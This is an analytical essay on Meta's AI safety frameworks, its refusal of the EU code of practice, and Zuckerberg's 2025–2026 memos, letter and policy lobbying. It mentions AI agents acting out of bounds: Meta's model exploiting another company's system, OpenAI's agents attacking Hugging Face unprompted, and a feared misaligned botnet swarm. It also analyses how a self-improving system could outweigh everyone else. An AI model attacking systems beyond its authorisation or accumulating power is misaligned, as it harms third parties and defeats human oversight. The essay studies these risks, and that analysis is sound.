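
In February 2025, the same week that the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025). In it, Meta named the catastrophes that its most advanced models might make possible and said when it would withhold a model or stop building one.

Meta had promised to write such a document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025,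 as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

Meta published the document a few days before the deadline. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models might be too dangerous to release as a "refreshing concession". It added that Meta had already committed to much of this in Seoul. The Seoul commitments were not legally binding and let each company set its own thresholds, so their value in Meta's case depends on where Meta set them.

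### Six catastrophic outcomes

In version 1.1 of the framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares companies' safety policies, dates to 14 July, Meta lists six outcomes it wants to prevent:

1. An AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help, from the first intrusion to the theft or ransom.
2. An AI system finds serious unknown flaws in popular software and exploits them before defenders can fix them.
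3. Long-running fraud, carried out at scale, does widespread economic damage.
4. People of low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
5. Highly skilled groups obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents.
6. Highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Fraud is a surprising inclusion, because a year earlier Meta had used phishing as its example of a harm that gave governments no reason to restrict models. The new scenario covers more elaborate schemes such as "pig butchering", in which a swindler befriends a victim over weeks before taking their money. In Meta's scenario, a model runs the entire scheme, from winning the victim's trust to moving the funds, for much less than criminals now pay on the black market. The framework treats such fraud as catastrophic because of its scale and low cost.

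An outcome had to meet four criteria to make the list. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. And its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The third criterion repeats the marginal-risk test, and the fourth rules out harms that build up slowly.

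The list does not include loss of control. Meta defined threat modelling as the study of how "threat actors" could use a model to cause a catastrophe, which does not cover a system that pursues its own aims without such a user. Meta mentioned deception by models only as something that could make test results unreliable. It wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its efforts across theoretical risks that its technology might never present, a position similar to LeCun's.

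### What Meta said it would do

For each outcome, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, each covering an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. In one scenario for chemical and biological weapons, a small cell of amateurs can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta classifies each model by how much it would help with any of the scenarios.

| Threshold | Test | Meta's response |
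|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough for the planned use | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release the model, limit access to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help | Release, with safeguards that depend on test results and the kind of release |

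A promise to stop development goes further than anything Meta had told NTIA or California's legislators. How much it binds Meta depends on the word "uniquely". Meta says a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that model.

If a rival released a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and Meta then trained one that was equally good at it, Meta's model would not count as critical, because the scenario could already occur without it. It would not clearly count as high either. Meta measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only existing resources, including AI models. People who already had the rival's model would gain nothing from Meta's. Read literally, the framework would let Meta class its model as moderate and release it.

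The rival's model might have filters and account checks that a downloaded copy of Meta's model would lack. Meta says its tests take account of how it plans to release a model, so its assessors could reach a stricter conclusion in this case, though the definitions don't require them to.

Meta can also change the critical threshold after a model reaches it. It would first pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, such as the difficulty of obtaining a restricted material, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and reclassify the model, perhaps as high. This is sensible in principle, since no single scenario covers the entire path, but Meta would be changing the test when it had the most reason to want a different result.

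Meta left much to judgement, writing that the science of evaluation was too immature for numerical limits and that experts would deliberate before "a leadership team" decided. The Future of Life Institute could not tell who was on that team and found no mention of an audit. For critical models, Meta promised security only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", although it had judged such models too dangerous to develop. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, also criticized the seemingly very high bar for cyberattacks and called the listed safeguards unpromising. Meta's examples include filtering out misuse and blocking users by location, neither of which works on a downloaded model.

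Meta's staff wrote in a public document that AI might one day put biological weapons within reach of small groups. Weeks later, according to published accounts, Meta's reply to the White House presented China as the danger. Such differences are usually between what a chief executive says and what the policy department files, but this one is between two company documents.

### The EU code's safety chapter

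The EU's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which was too small for SB 1047 to cover, had used nearly four times as many, so Meta could expect its next big model to qualify.

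These duties are binding, but the code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means.

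Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a developer identifies a model's risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. Meta's framework already contained parts of this process.

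| What the code's safety chapter asks | What Meta's framework, version 1.1, promised |
|---|---|
| Always assess weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Assessment of chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud |
| Set measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin | Three thresholds, which experts apply without fixed numbers |
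| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No development above the critical threshold and no release above the high one |
| Give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Outside experts where appropriate; anyone can examine an open model |
| Send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market | Model cards and research papers for the public |
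| Make named executives responsible, and keep those who monitor risk apart from product development | Decisions by an unspecified leadership team |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No equivalent |

Meta had accepted the central idea, that a developer should decide in advance which risks are too great and hold back a model that exceeds them, but it had not agreed to let a regulator see the reasoning. Under the code, the report to the AI Office must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, include all relevant test results and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. An official could use these to check whether a developer had run a test badly or interpreted the results too favorably, which readers of a model card usually cannot do.

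Parts of the code are easier for developers of open models to meet than Meta's complaints about regulation might suggest. A developer can give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights. The security requirements end once the weights are public, and they never apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. Other parts are harder for a company like Meta to meet. Safeguards have to withstand retraining meant to remove them, and Meta had told NTIA that it knew of no way to guarantee this. The code also calls for a developer to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is impossible once the weights are public.

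### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he also sided with European companies that wanted more time, and said the overreach would "throttle" the development and use of advanced models in Europe.

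In the published remarks, Kaplan did not name a measure that went too far, but the code has several candidates. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the code, this includes forecasting when they will reach their next risk tier, describing their plans for the following six months, and having a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers. Kaplan's point about uncertainty also has some basis, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But refusing to sign didn't remove that uncertainty, because Meta still had to comply with the Act without an agreed method of doing so. Kroet also reported that companies outside the code could expect more inspections.

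Meta could have signed only part of the code. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025) reported on 31 July that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its main objection, which would be understandable while authors were suing it over Llama's training data.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leaders had all warned of extinction, signed the code. In this case they accepted more oversight than Meta did, as one would expect from the critics' baseline argument if the warnings had some effect on policy. But Microsoft, whose chief executive did not share those fears, also signed. So did IBM, Meta's partner in the AI Alliance, and Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. A company could evidently sign without fearing catastrophe or giving up open release.

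Meta's refusal to sign the code may have had more to do with its relations with the European Commission than with its views on AI risk. In April 2025 the Commission fined the company €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which might reasonably have made Meta hesitate to volunteer more documents to it. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous Meta thought its models were.

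### The memo of 30 July

Twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg published a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and said superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across the board, was "now in sight". LeCun, by contrast, had spent two years telling the public that researchers could not yet build anything as clever as a house cat.

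Zuckerberg imagined everyone having their own superintelligence, which would help them reach their goals, make things, be better friends and become who they wanted to be. He expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become people's main computers. He said that others in the industry, whom he did not name, instead wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He thought the rest of the decade would probably decide whether the technology became a tool for individuals or a force for replacing "large swaths of society".

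Zuckerberg overstated the contrast between Meta and other labs. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell assistants to individuals, and an AI that serves one person's goals can still do another person's job. A freelance designer whose clients all have a personal superintelligence may be as likely to lose work as one whose employer buys an automated system. He did not explain how Meta's version would prevent this.

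His vision also suits Meta's business. On the day he published the memo, he credited better AI recommendations with a 5% increase in the time people spent on Facebook that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). An assistant that "knows us deeply" could be very useful but also very persuasive, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess. The code singles out personalised targeting over long conversations in which people don't notice the influence, and Meta's framework had no threshold for that.

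Zuckerberg wrote two sentences about safety. He said that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he did not name, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence he returned to the goal of empowering people as much as possible.

A year after arguing that openness made AI safer, Zuckerberg was giving safety as a reason to publish less. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, thought the change suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back open release, and noted that the condition he had attached to open release in 2024 allowed for this.

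According to *META (2025 - Q2)*, a summary by the financial site Dafinchi, Meta said on that day's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that it planned to keep publishing leading open models but was cautious about sharing extremely large ones, for reasons of both safety and competition. The memo does not give competition as a reason. Competition is a concern because very large models are expensive to train and few outsiders can run them, so Meta's richest rivals may benefit most from free copies. Zuckerberg had dismissed that worry in his 2024 essay.

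### Rhetoric or admission

The memo can be read as ordinary corporate optimism with a cautious clause about open source. Zuckerberg called himself "extremely optimistic", described no catastrophe and gave no probability of one. His caution about open source repeated what he had said in 2024, and it suited a company that might soon want to sell or protect its best models. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2025) took roughly this view, calling the memo a "critical pivot" towards closed models, with a sentence on safety that also mattered for Meta's business. On this reading, Meta's record still looked consistent, because its leaders voiced little concern and its policy staff asked for little regulation.

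The other reading gives more weight to what Zuckerberg said he was seeing. He stated the safety concerns as his own, whereas in 2024 he had mostly attributed concerns about catastrophic risks to other people. They were about a technology that he said was in sight and had begun to improve itself. He also thought they might justify limiting open release, which Meta had defended before NTIA, in Sacramento and at the White House, so he probably took them seriously. Yet he proposed no law, test or agency, and Meta had just refused to sign a code that lists self-improvement among the possible sources of loss of control. On this reading, Meta now had the kind of gap between its statements and its filings that critics find at OpenAI.

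The second reading seems closer to the text, but it doesn't show how large the gap was. Zuckerberg's "novel safety concerns" could mean anything from better scams to human extinction, and the rule that would match them depends on which he meant. Competition is also reason enough to stop giving away expensive models, so Meta's willingness to publish less is little evidence of how worried he was.

Meta later replaced the Frontier AI Framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which opens with the memo's vision of personal superintelligence for everyone and adds loss of control to the list of catastrophic risks. Meta also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down and do not seek power by coercion. A model now reaches the critical threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, whereas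 the first version required it to "uniquely" enable one. Pointing to an equally dangerous rival would therefore be a much weaker excuse.

The second version also fills several of the gaps between Meta's promises and the EU code. It makes the company's chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk responsible for the process. Meta promises a report on every advanced model it releases, open or closed, and a confidential channel for staff to report breaches. Where appropriate, it will give "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

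Meta therefore came to treat something its chief scientist had called preposterous as a catastrophic risk. This is some evidence that the memo's concerns were real, though Meta may also have been preparing for regulators. It wrote that it could publish further reports if regulatory requirements changed, and the AI Act's duties applied to its models in Europe whether or not it had signed the code.

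## Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter and Meta's policy requests that year

Alexandr Wang's division at Meta launched its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. By July developers could pay to use an upgraded version, Muse Spark 1.1, but only on Meta's servers, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Muse Spark 1.1 To Take On OpenAI And Anthropic* (2026). Two years earlier Zuckerberg had written that selling access to models was not Meta's business. In the days before his letter, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another company's system during a security test, which Meta attributed to a contractor's misconfiguration, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*.

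Zuckerberg's letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, came out on 10 August, the same day as the open-weight model Muse Glimmer. The letter is about 6,500 words long and is probably the memo that Axios had heard about in July. Zuckerberg repeated his 2025 memo's promise of a personal superintelligence for everyone, and added a theory of how to keep superintelligence safe and a set of requests to the US government.

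### Doom and peril

Zuckerberg found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". He could not understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it. He also objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, arguing that absolute power had rarely been benevolent.

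These complaints are about his rivals' motives and the remedy they propose. He did not say they were wrong about the danger. Near the end of the letter, in a section with "Existential Risk" in its heading, he described the concern that AI could gain so much power that it "at worst puts humanity in peril". He was reporting a worry there, and he gave no probability. But he had already listed keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on. In discussing AI systems that improve themselves, he also wrote in his own voice of "the singular superintelligence we fear".

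Zuckerberg also answered his own question about motives, writing that any lab that does not let its AI devote substantial computing power to improving itself "will inherently fall behind". Rivals who worry about the technology give much the same reason for building it. They say that if it is coming anyway, they would rather not leave it to somebody else.

Some of Zuckerberg's senior staff were more alarmed than he was. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government for a framework to slow and oversee AI development. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, one of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research. Nobody that senior at Meta had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

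### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg thinks most of the field misunderstands safety. On his account, other developers hope that with enough time they can perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, an idea he calls "fundamentally flawed". His alternative goes roughly like this:

1. People want different and sometimes opposite things, so no single system can be benevolent to everyone.
2. If one system, or the few people who own it, held most of the power, everyone else would be worse off.
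3. People and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, as they do in democracies and markets.
4. The safest course is therefore to give everyone a superintelligent agent that serves their own goals, preferably from several labs whose models have different values.
5. People won't trust an agent with their private affairs unless it serves them, so once billions of people use such agents, developers will have solved alignment.
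6. Self-improving systems could upset the balance, so people must direct the large majority of computing power.

The premise that people's values conflict is true, but it does not rule out the kind of alignment that matters for preventing extinction. Hinton and Russell fear an AI with goals that no human holds. People who disagree about taxes and religion still agree that they do not want a machine to kill them, and a developer could try to build that shared preference into its AI while leaving the rest to users. Zuckerberg accepts this when he says agents would keep within "important legal and safety boundaries". Someone has to choose those boundaries and train every agent to respect them, which is the technical problem he had set aside.

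In his first analogy, one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. This is plausible, particularly for people who can't afford a lawyer now. But it depends on features of a courtroom, such as two sides, fixed rules and a judge whom neither side controls, and on the lawyers being about equally good. Elsewhere in the letter, Zuckerberg plans a free service for everyone and an auction for extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still have the better lawyer.

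Zuckerberg's cybersecurity analogy has the same form. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that a world in which everyone had one would be more secure, because the same tools would find and fix the holes. He cites the July attack on Hugging Face and says that companies handling such incidents had used open models to patch their systems. This is evidence for his side. He does not mention Meta's own incident, or that the Hugging Face attackers were OpenAI's agents, which no user had told to attack anyone.

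Zuckerberg also drops the assumption of equality when he turns to practical steps against hackers and terrorists. Defenders, he writes, "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they stop. He wants the government to see new models early and suggests that it might have "some period of advantage" in using them. These ideas are sensible, and widely available AI is compatible with better-equipped police. But they rest on a different theory of safety from the analogies, because here security comes from keeping some people ahead of others.

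He offers no such analogy for biology, and a helpful one would be hard to find, because the victims of a released pathogen gain nothing from their neighbours' ability to design one too. Zuckerberg urges humility about biology because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He may be right about motive, but attacks may also have been rare because few people had the skill, and Meta's own framework had treated lack of skill as a barrier AI could lower.

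Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Platformer objects that he never explains how this would handle a harm that nobody can learn from and then fix, such as an engineered pandemic. The objection is strong, and Meta's framework supports it, because it commits the company to test a model and withhold it before anyone is harmed. Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with Meta, but that does not weaken the argument.

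### Whether adoption would show that alignment works

Zuckerberg's most ambitious claim in the letter is that wide adoption of AI agents would prove they are aligned. He reasons that people will not use agents that act against them, so billions of users would be evidence that developers had solved alignment. He adds that those users would be constantly scrutinising the agents.

Mass use is a good way to find visible faults that occur often across all users. Suppose an agent acts against its user once in every 100,000 tasks, and each person gives it ten tasks a day. The average user would encounter the fault about once in 27 years and would have good reason to trust the agent. Across a billion users, however, the fault would occur 100,000 times a day, and journalists and researchers would soon notice. Mass use is a poor way to find faults that nobody can see, such as subtly bad advice, or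 faults that appear only in a rare situation and then in every copy at once.

That last possibility is also a problem for the balance of power. A billion agents running on the same model may all fail in the same way, so the number of independent checks is closer to the number of labs than to the number of users. Zuckerberg partly recognizes this when he says that it would help to have several labs with different values.

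People also adopt products before they know whether the products serve them. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. It had 730,000 downloads in about five days, and by the end of the month it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau*, an article on a French technology site. Five days is too short for anyone to have scrutinised it properly. The same article reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site, citing risks to privacy and security. This is a small example in Zuckerberg's favour, because it is the sort of check by a competing institution that he describes.

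Meta's social networks are the obvious test of the general principle. They have billions of users, but the courts must decide whether they serve those users' interests. In the Bloomberg column *Don't buy Zuckerberg's 'good guy of AI' act*, Lee (2026) described the company as paying hundreds of millions of dollars in damages for harming children. Platformer said that four American states were seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties.

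### One system that outweighs the rest

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system makes itself better, then uses its improved abilities to make itself better again. Zuckerberg says that such a system might get 100 times or more intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. This is a way his own safety scheme could fail, and he deserves credit for including it.

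If the system runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *g* times as much out of each unit as everyone else does, it outweighs the rest when *s* × *g* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *g*). When *g* is 100, that fraction is just under 1%.

Zuckerberg proposes that labs commit "the significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals and use enough of the rest on self-improvement to stay competitive. He gives no figure. If people directed 90%, the remaining tenth would outweigh their share once *g* passed nine, and would have eleven times its weight at a *g* of 100. The proposal works only if the gains spread, so that people's agents also run on the improved methods and *g* falls back towards one. Zuckerberg expects innovations to spread within months. But then safety depends on how quickly a self-improving system, or the company that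 owns it, shares what it has found, and dividing the computing power does little by itself.

He also considers a solution in which several labs reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems check each other. This would require some of them to be benevolent, and he says it is unclear whether anyone could count on that. He thinks an AI directing its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as the overall balance favours people. He says labs should monitor such a system's objectives and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour, but he does not say who would decide when to do so.

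### Requests to the government

Zuckerberg scatters his policy requests through the letter. Gathered together, the main ones are:

1. Leading labs should give the government intermediate checkpoints of new models, which are copies saved partway through training, and lend it technical staff.
2. Labs should help the government secure critical infrastructure and help the police identify people who misuse AI.
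3. The government should not apply a rigid review process and timeline in every case, and should be wary of any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month".
4. Export controls on chips should continue.
5. American policy should loosen restrictions on training data, protect distillation (training one model on another's output) and leave people free to use foreign open models.
6. The government should limit the physical production and distribution of dangerous biological and chemical materials, and speed up the approval of new treatments.
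7. The country should build power plants and data centres faster.

The offer of early checkpoints is valuable because officials would learn what a model could do before its developer finished it. They would have more time to protect power grids and hospitals than a review just before release would give them. An early copy is less useful for judging safeguards, since developers usually do much of the safety training late. Officials would also have no power to delay a release if they found something alarming, and an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is out.

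The only binding rules Zuckerberg wants would apply to chip makers and suppliers of dangerous materials, and would not change what Meta may train or publish. Controls on materials are a good idea, because a would-be bioterrorist needs ingredients as well as instructions, but they complement rules on models rather than replace them.

Zuckerberg argues against delay by claiming that AI innovations spread so fast that even a two-month lead is valuable. A one-month review would then use up half of that lead, but it would probably shorten the lead by less than that. If foreign developers catch up by copying what American companies release, a later release also delays the copying, and the lead shrinks only by the progress they make on their own. Zuckerberg concedes that a longer delay might be safer when American labs are further ahead.

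His request on distillation is in tension with the same worry, because Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models just as Meta can. A legal right to distil would therefore help the rivals whom he wants chip controls to slow. Platformer sees a commercial motive, since distillation would let Meta build on the work of labs that are ahead of it. It sees the same motive in the requests on training data, which would help Meta against authors and artists who are suing it, and on chip controls, which would help its open models compete with Chinese ones. Platformer grants that most companies' proposals suit their business. It is odd, though, that Zuckerberg asks the government for nothing to address the gravest danger in his letter, a self-improving system that outweighs everyone else.

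### The board's new power

Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest, including his own, for him to be the sole decision-maker. He encouraged other labs to do something similar and thought an industry-wide version would help.

This goes further than the 2025 framework, which left the decision to an unspecified "leadership team," but it has two weaknesses. Zuckerberg controls Meta, as he acknowledges in the letter, so he can remove the directors who check him. The board also decides only on releases. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario is a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them to itself, but under the arrangement he describes, the board would never review a model that Meta used only internally, perhaps to improve itself.

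### Pre-release review and the telephone

In the months before the letter, the Trump administration had been trying to arrange for officials to examine new models before their release. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was formerly called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it.

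Later that month the White House invited the leaders of five companies, including Meta, to watch Trump sign an executive order setting up a voluntary vetting process, but he postponed the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the order disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it. Semafor, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks were among those who persuaded the White House to call off the signing, and that OpenAI had supported the order. According to Fortune (2026), citing Politico, Sacks's reasons were that voluntary vetting might work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Zuckerberg's reasons may have been different.

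Trump signed an order on 2 June after all, under which developers may offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Three weeks later Meta was the only major American developer without a review agreement, and officials were emailing to press it to sign one, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, which relayed a New York Times report. Meta replied that it shared the administration's goals, was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. Zuckerberg's proposal in August that labs share unfinished models with the government therefore went further than the agreement Meta had been slow to accept.

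A week after the letter, Zuckerberg spoke to Trump about plans for a national AI regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's report that Zuckerberg raised concerns. The White House was considering two models. One resembled FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, and the other resembled the film industry's voluntary ratings. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) describes a milder call than its headline suggests. Trump had called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed should share Trump's light-touch approach. The reports relied on one unnamed senior official.

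Leaked accounts like these deserve caution because the people who leak them usually have their own aims. But reports published in May and September, about two different proposals, both describe Zuckerberg arguing for less oversight, and Meta's spending is consistent with this. Platformer counted four political action committees that the company had created to fight state AI laws, with $65 million to spend in 2026. Zuckerberg wrote in the letter, "Government policy is necessary to ensure a positive future", but the policies he is known to have discussed with the White House that year were ones he wanted to soften or stop.

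### September and October

On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg posted his disagreement on X. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely can. As an example, he said Meta had held back its Muse agent for months to make it safer, without first asking its competitors to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026, an Associated Press report). In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) placed his position close to that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

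The delay does show that a company can hold back a product without a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that a month's delay could endanger American leadership. Presumably Zuckerberg objects to delays the government imposes, not to those a company chooses.

He gave two reasons why companies would choose well. The first was competition. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, because people do not want agents that disobey them. This gives companies a reason to prevent harm to their customers, but not to strangers, such as the victims of a customer whose obedient agent helps him attack a water company. The second was legal liability, which does give companies a reason to protect strangers from ordinary accidents, but a pandemic could cost more than any company is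 able to pay. Meta had also spent the summer of 2024 fighting SB 1047, partly because the bill would have made developers liable for what other people did with their models.

He was more open to outside testing. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as calling independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanting more of them. He also repeated the promise to spend most computing power on serving people and said Meta "has made this commitment". Nobody outside Meta can check that commitment without a figure and a way to measure it.

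On 29 September Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. The Financial Times reported that Zuckerberg played a prominent part in the accord, according to Khaberni's *زوكربيرغ لا يخشى خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة*, a Jordanian summary of his interview with the newspaper. That is easy to believe, since the committee looks much like the industry-wide version of Meta's board arrangement that he wanted in August. The external auditor goes further than his August letter did.

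In the same interview, Zuckerberg played down the risk of losing control of AI. He said he was much closer to seeing it as a technology that engineers can make safe with ordinary safeguards than as something like a person with a will of its own. This view resembles LeCun's position in 2023. It differs sharply from the August passage about a system that might outweigh everyone else, although Zuckerberg could reply that the balance of power is itself a safeguard.

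Meta's releases that autumn did not follow the letter very closely either. The company announced Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model to date. Khaberni reported that Meta meant to keep the model closed and reserve the strongest versions for businesses. According to the French article, the announcement contained no benchmark results, and Meta promised a full report with further safety evaluations "soon". Meta had promised in its scaling framework to publish a report on every advanced model, but this one was to follow the release.

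Zuckerberg had written that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and in mid-October the company did so, publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*), about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Meta calls it the most powerful open model from an American company, according to The News International's *Meta releases Muse Spark for Mac-optimized AI*. Meta had been wary of sharing very large models in 2025.

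### The danger Meta asserted and the rules it wanted

In 2024 Zuckerberg attributed the worst fears about AI to other people, and Meta's filing to NTIA discussed weapons and hackers because the agency had asked about them. In 2025 he wrote of "novel safety concerns" without naming them, while Meta's reply to the White House presented China as the danger. In August 2026 he raised loss of control without being asked, treated it as something Meta had to work on, and explained one way it could happen. He treated it as a future risk but not a distant one, since he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. He still gave no probability, and by October he sounded less worried.

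His position on binding rules changed much less. Meta opposed binding law on AI in 2024 and refused to sign the EU's code in 2025. In 2026 Zuckerberg accepted that the government should see models early, that outsiders should evaluate them and that directors should approve their release, but a developer could drop any of these practices without breaking a law. He resisted fixed review periods, limits on what individuals can do with AI, and restrictions on open models, wherever the models come from.

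The letter alone cannot show how Meta describes these dangers to officials, because neither an essay nor a phone call is a filing. It does contain both a risk and a policy position to compare. Zuckerberg described how one company's system could overpower everyone else, and then left each company to decide how much computing power to give its system.

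## Whether Meta can serve as a baseline for other companies

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all backed slowing AI development in some form. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.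 These endorsements are weaker evidence of fear than Amodei's essay, since a person can agree to go slower without saying what worries them, but both men had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Critics compare the companies with Meta to see whether such fears affect what the companies ask of governments. Zuckerberg complicated the comparison that August by describing how a self-improving system could overpower everyone else.

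### What a baseline has to remove

Suppose an observer scores how strict a rule each company requests in a filing. Three things contribute to the score:

- *o*, what the office's questions and politics would draw from any company
- *i*, what the company's commercial interests add or take away
- *b*, what its leaders' beliefs about danger add

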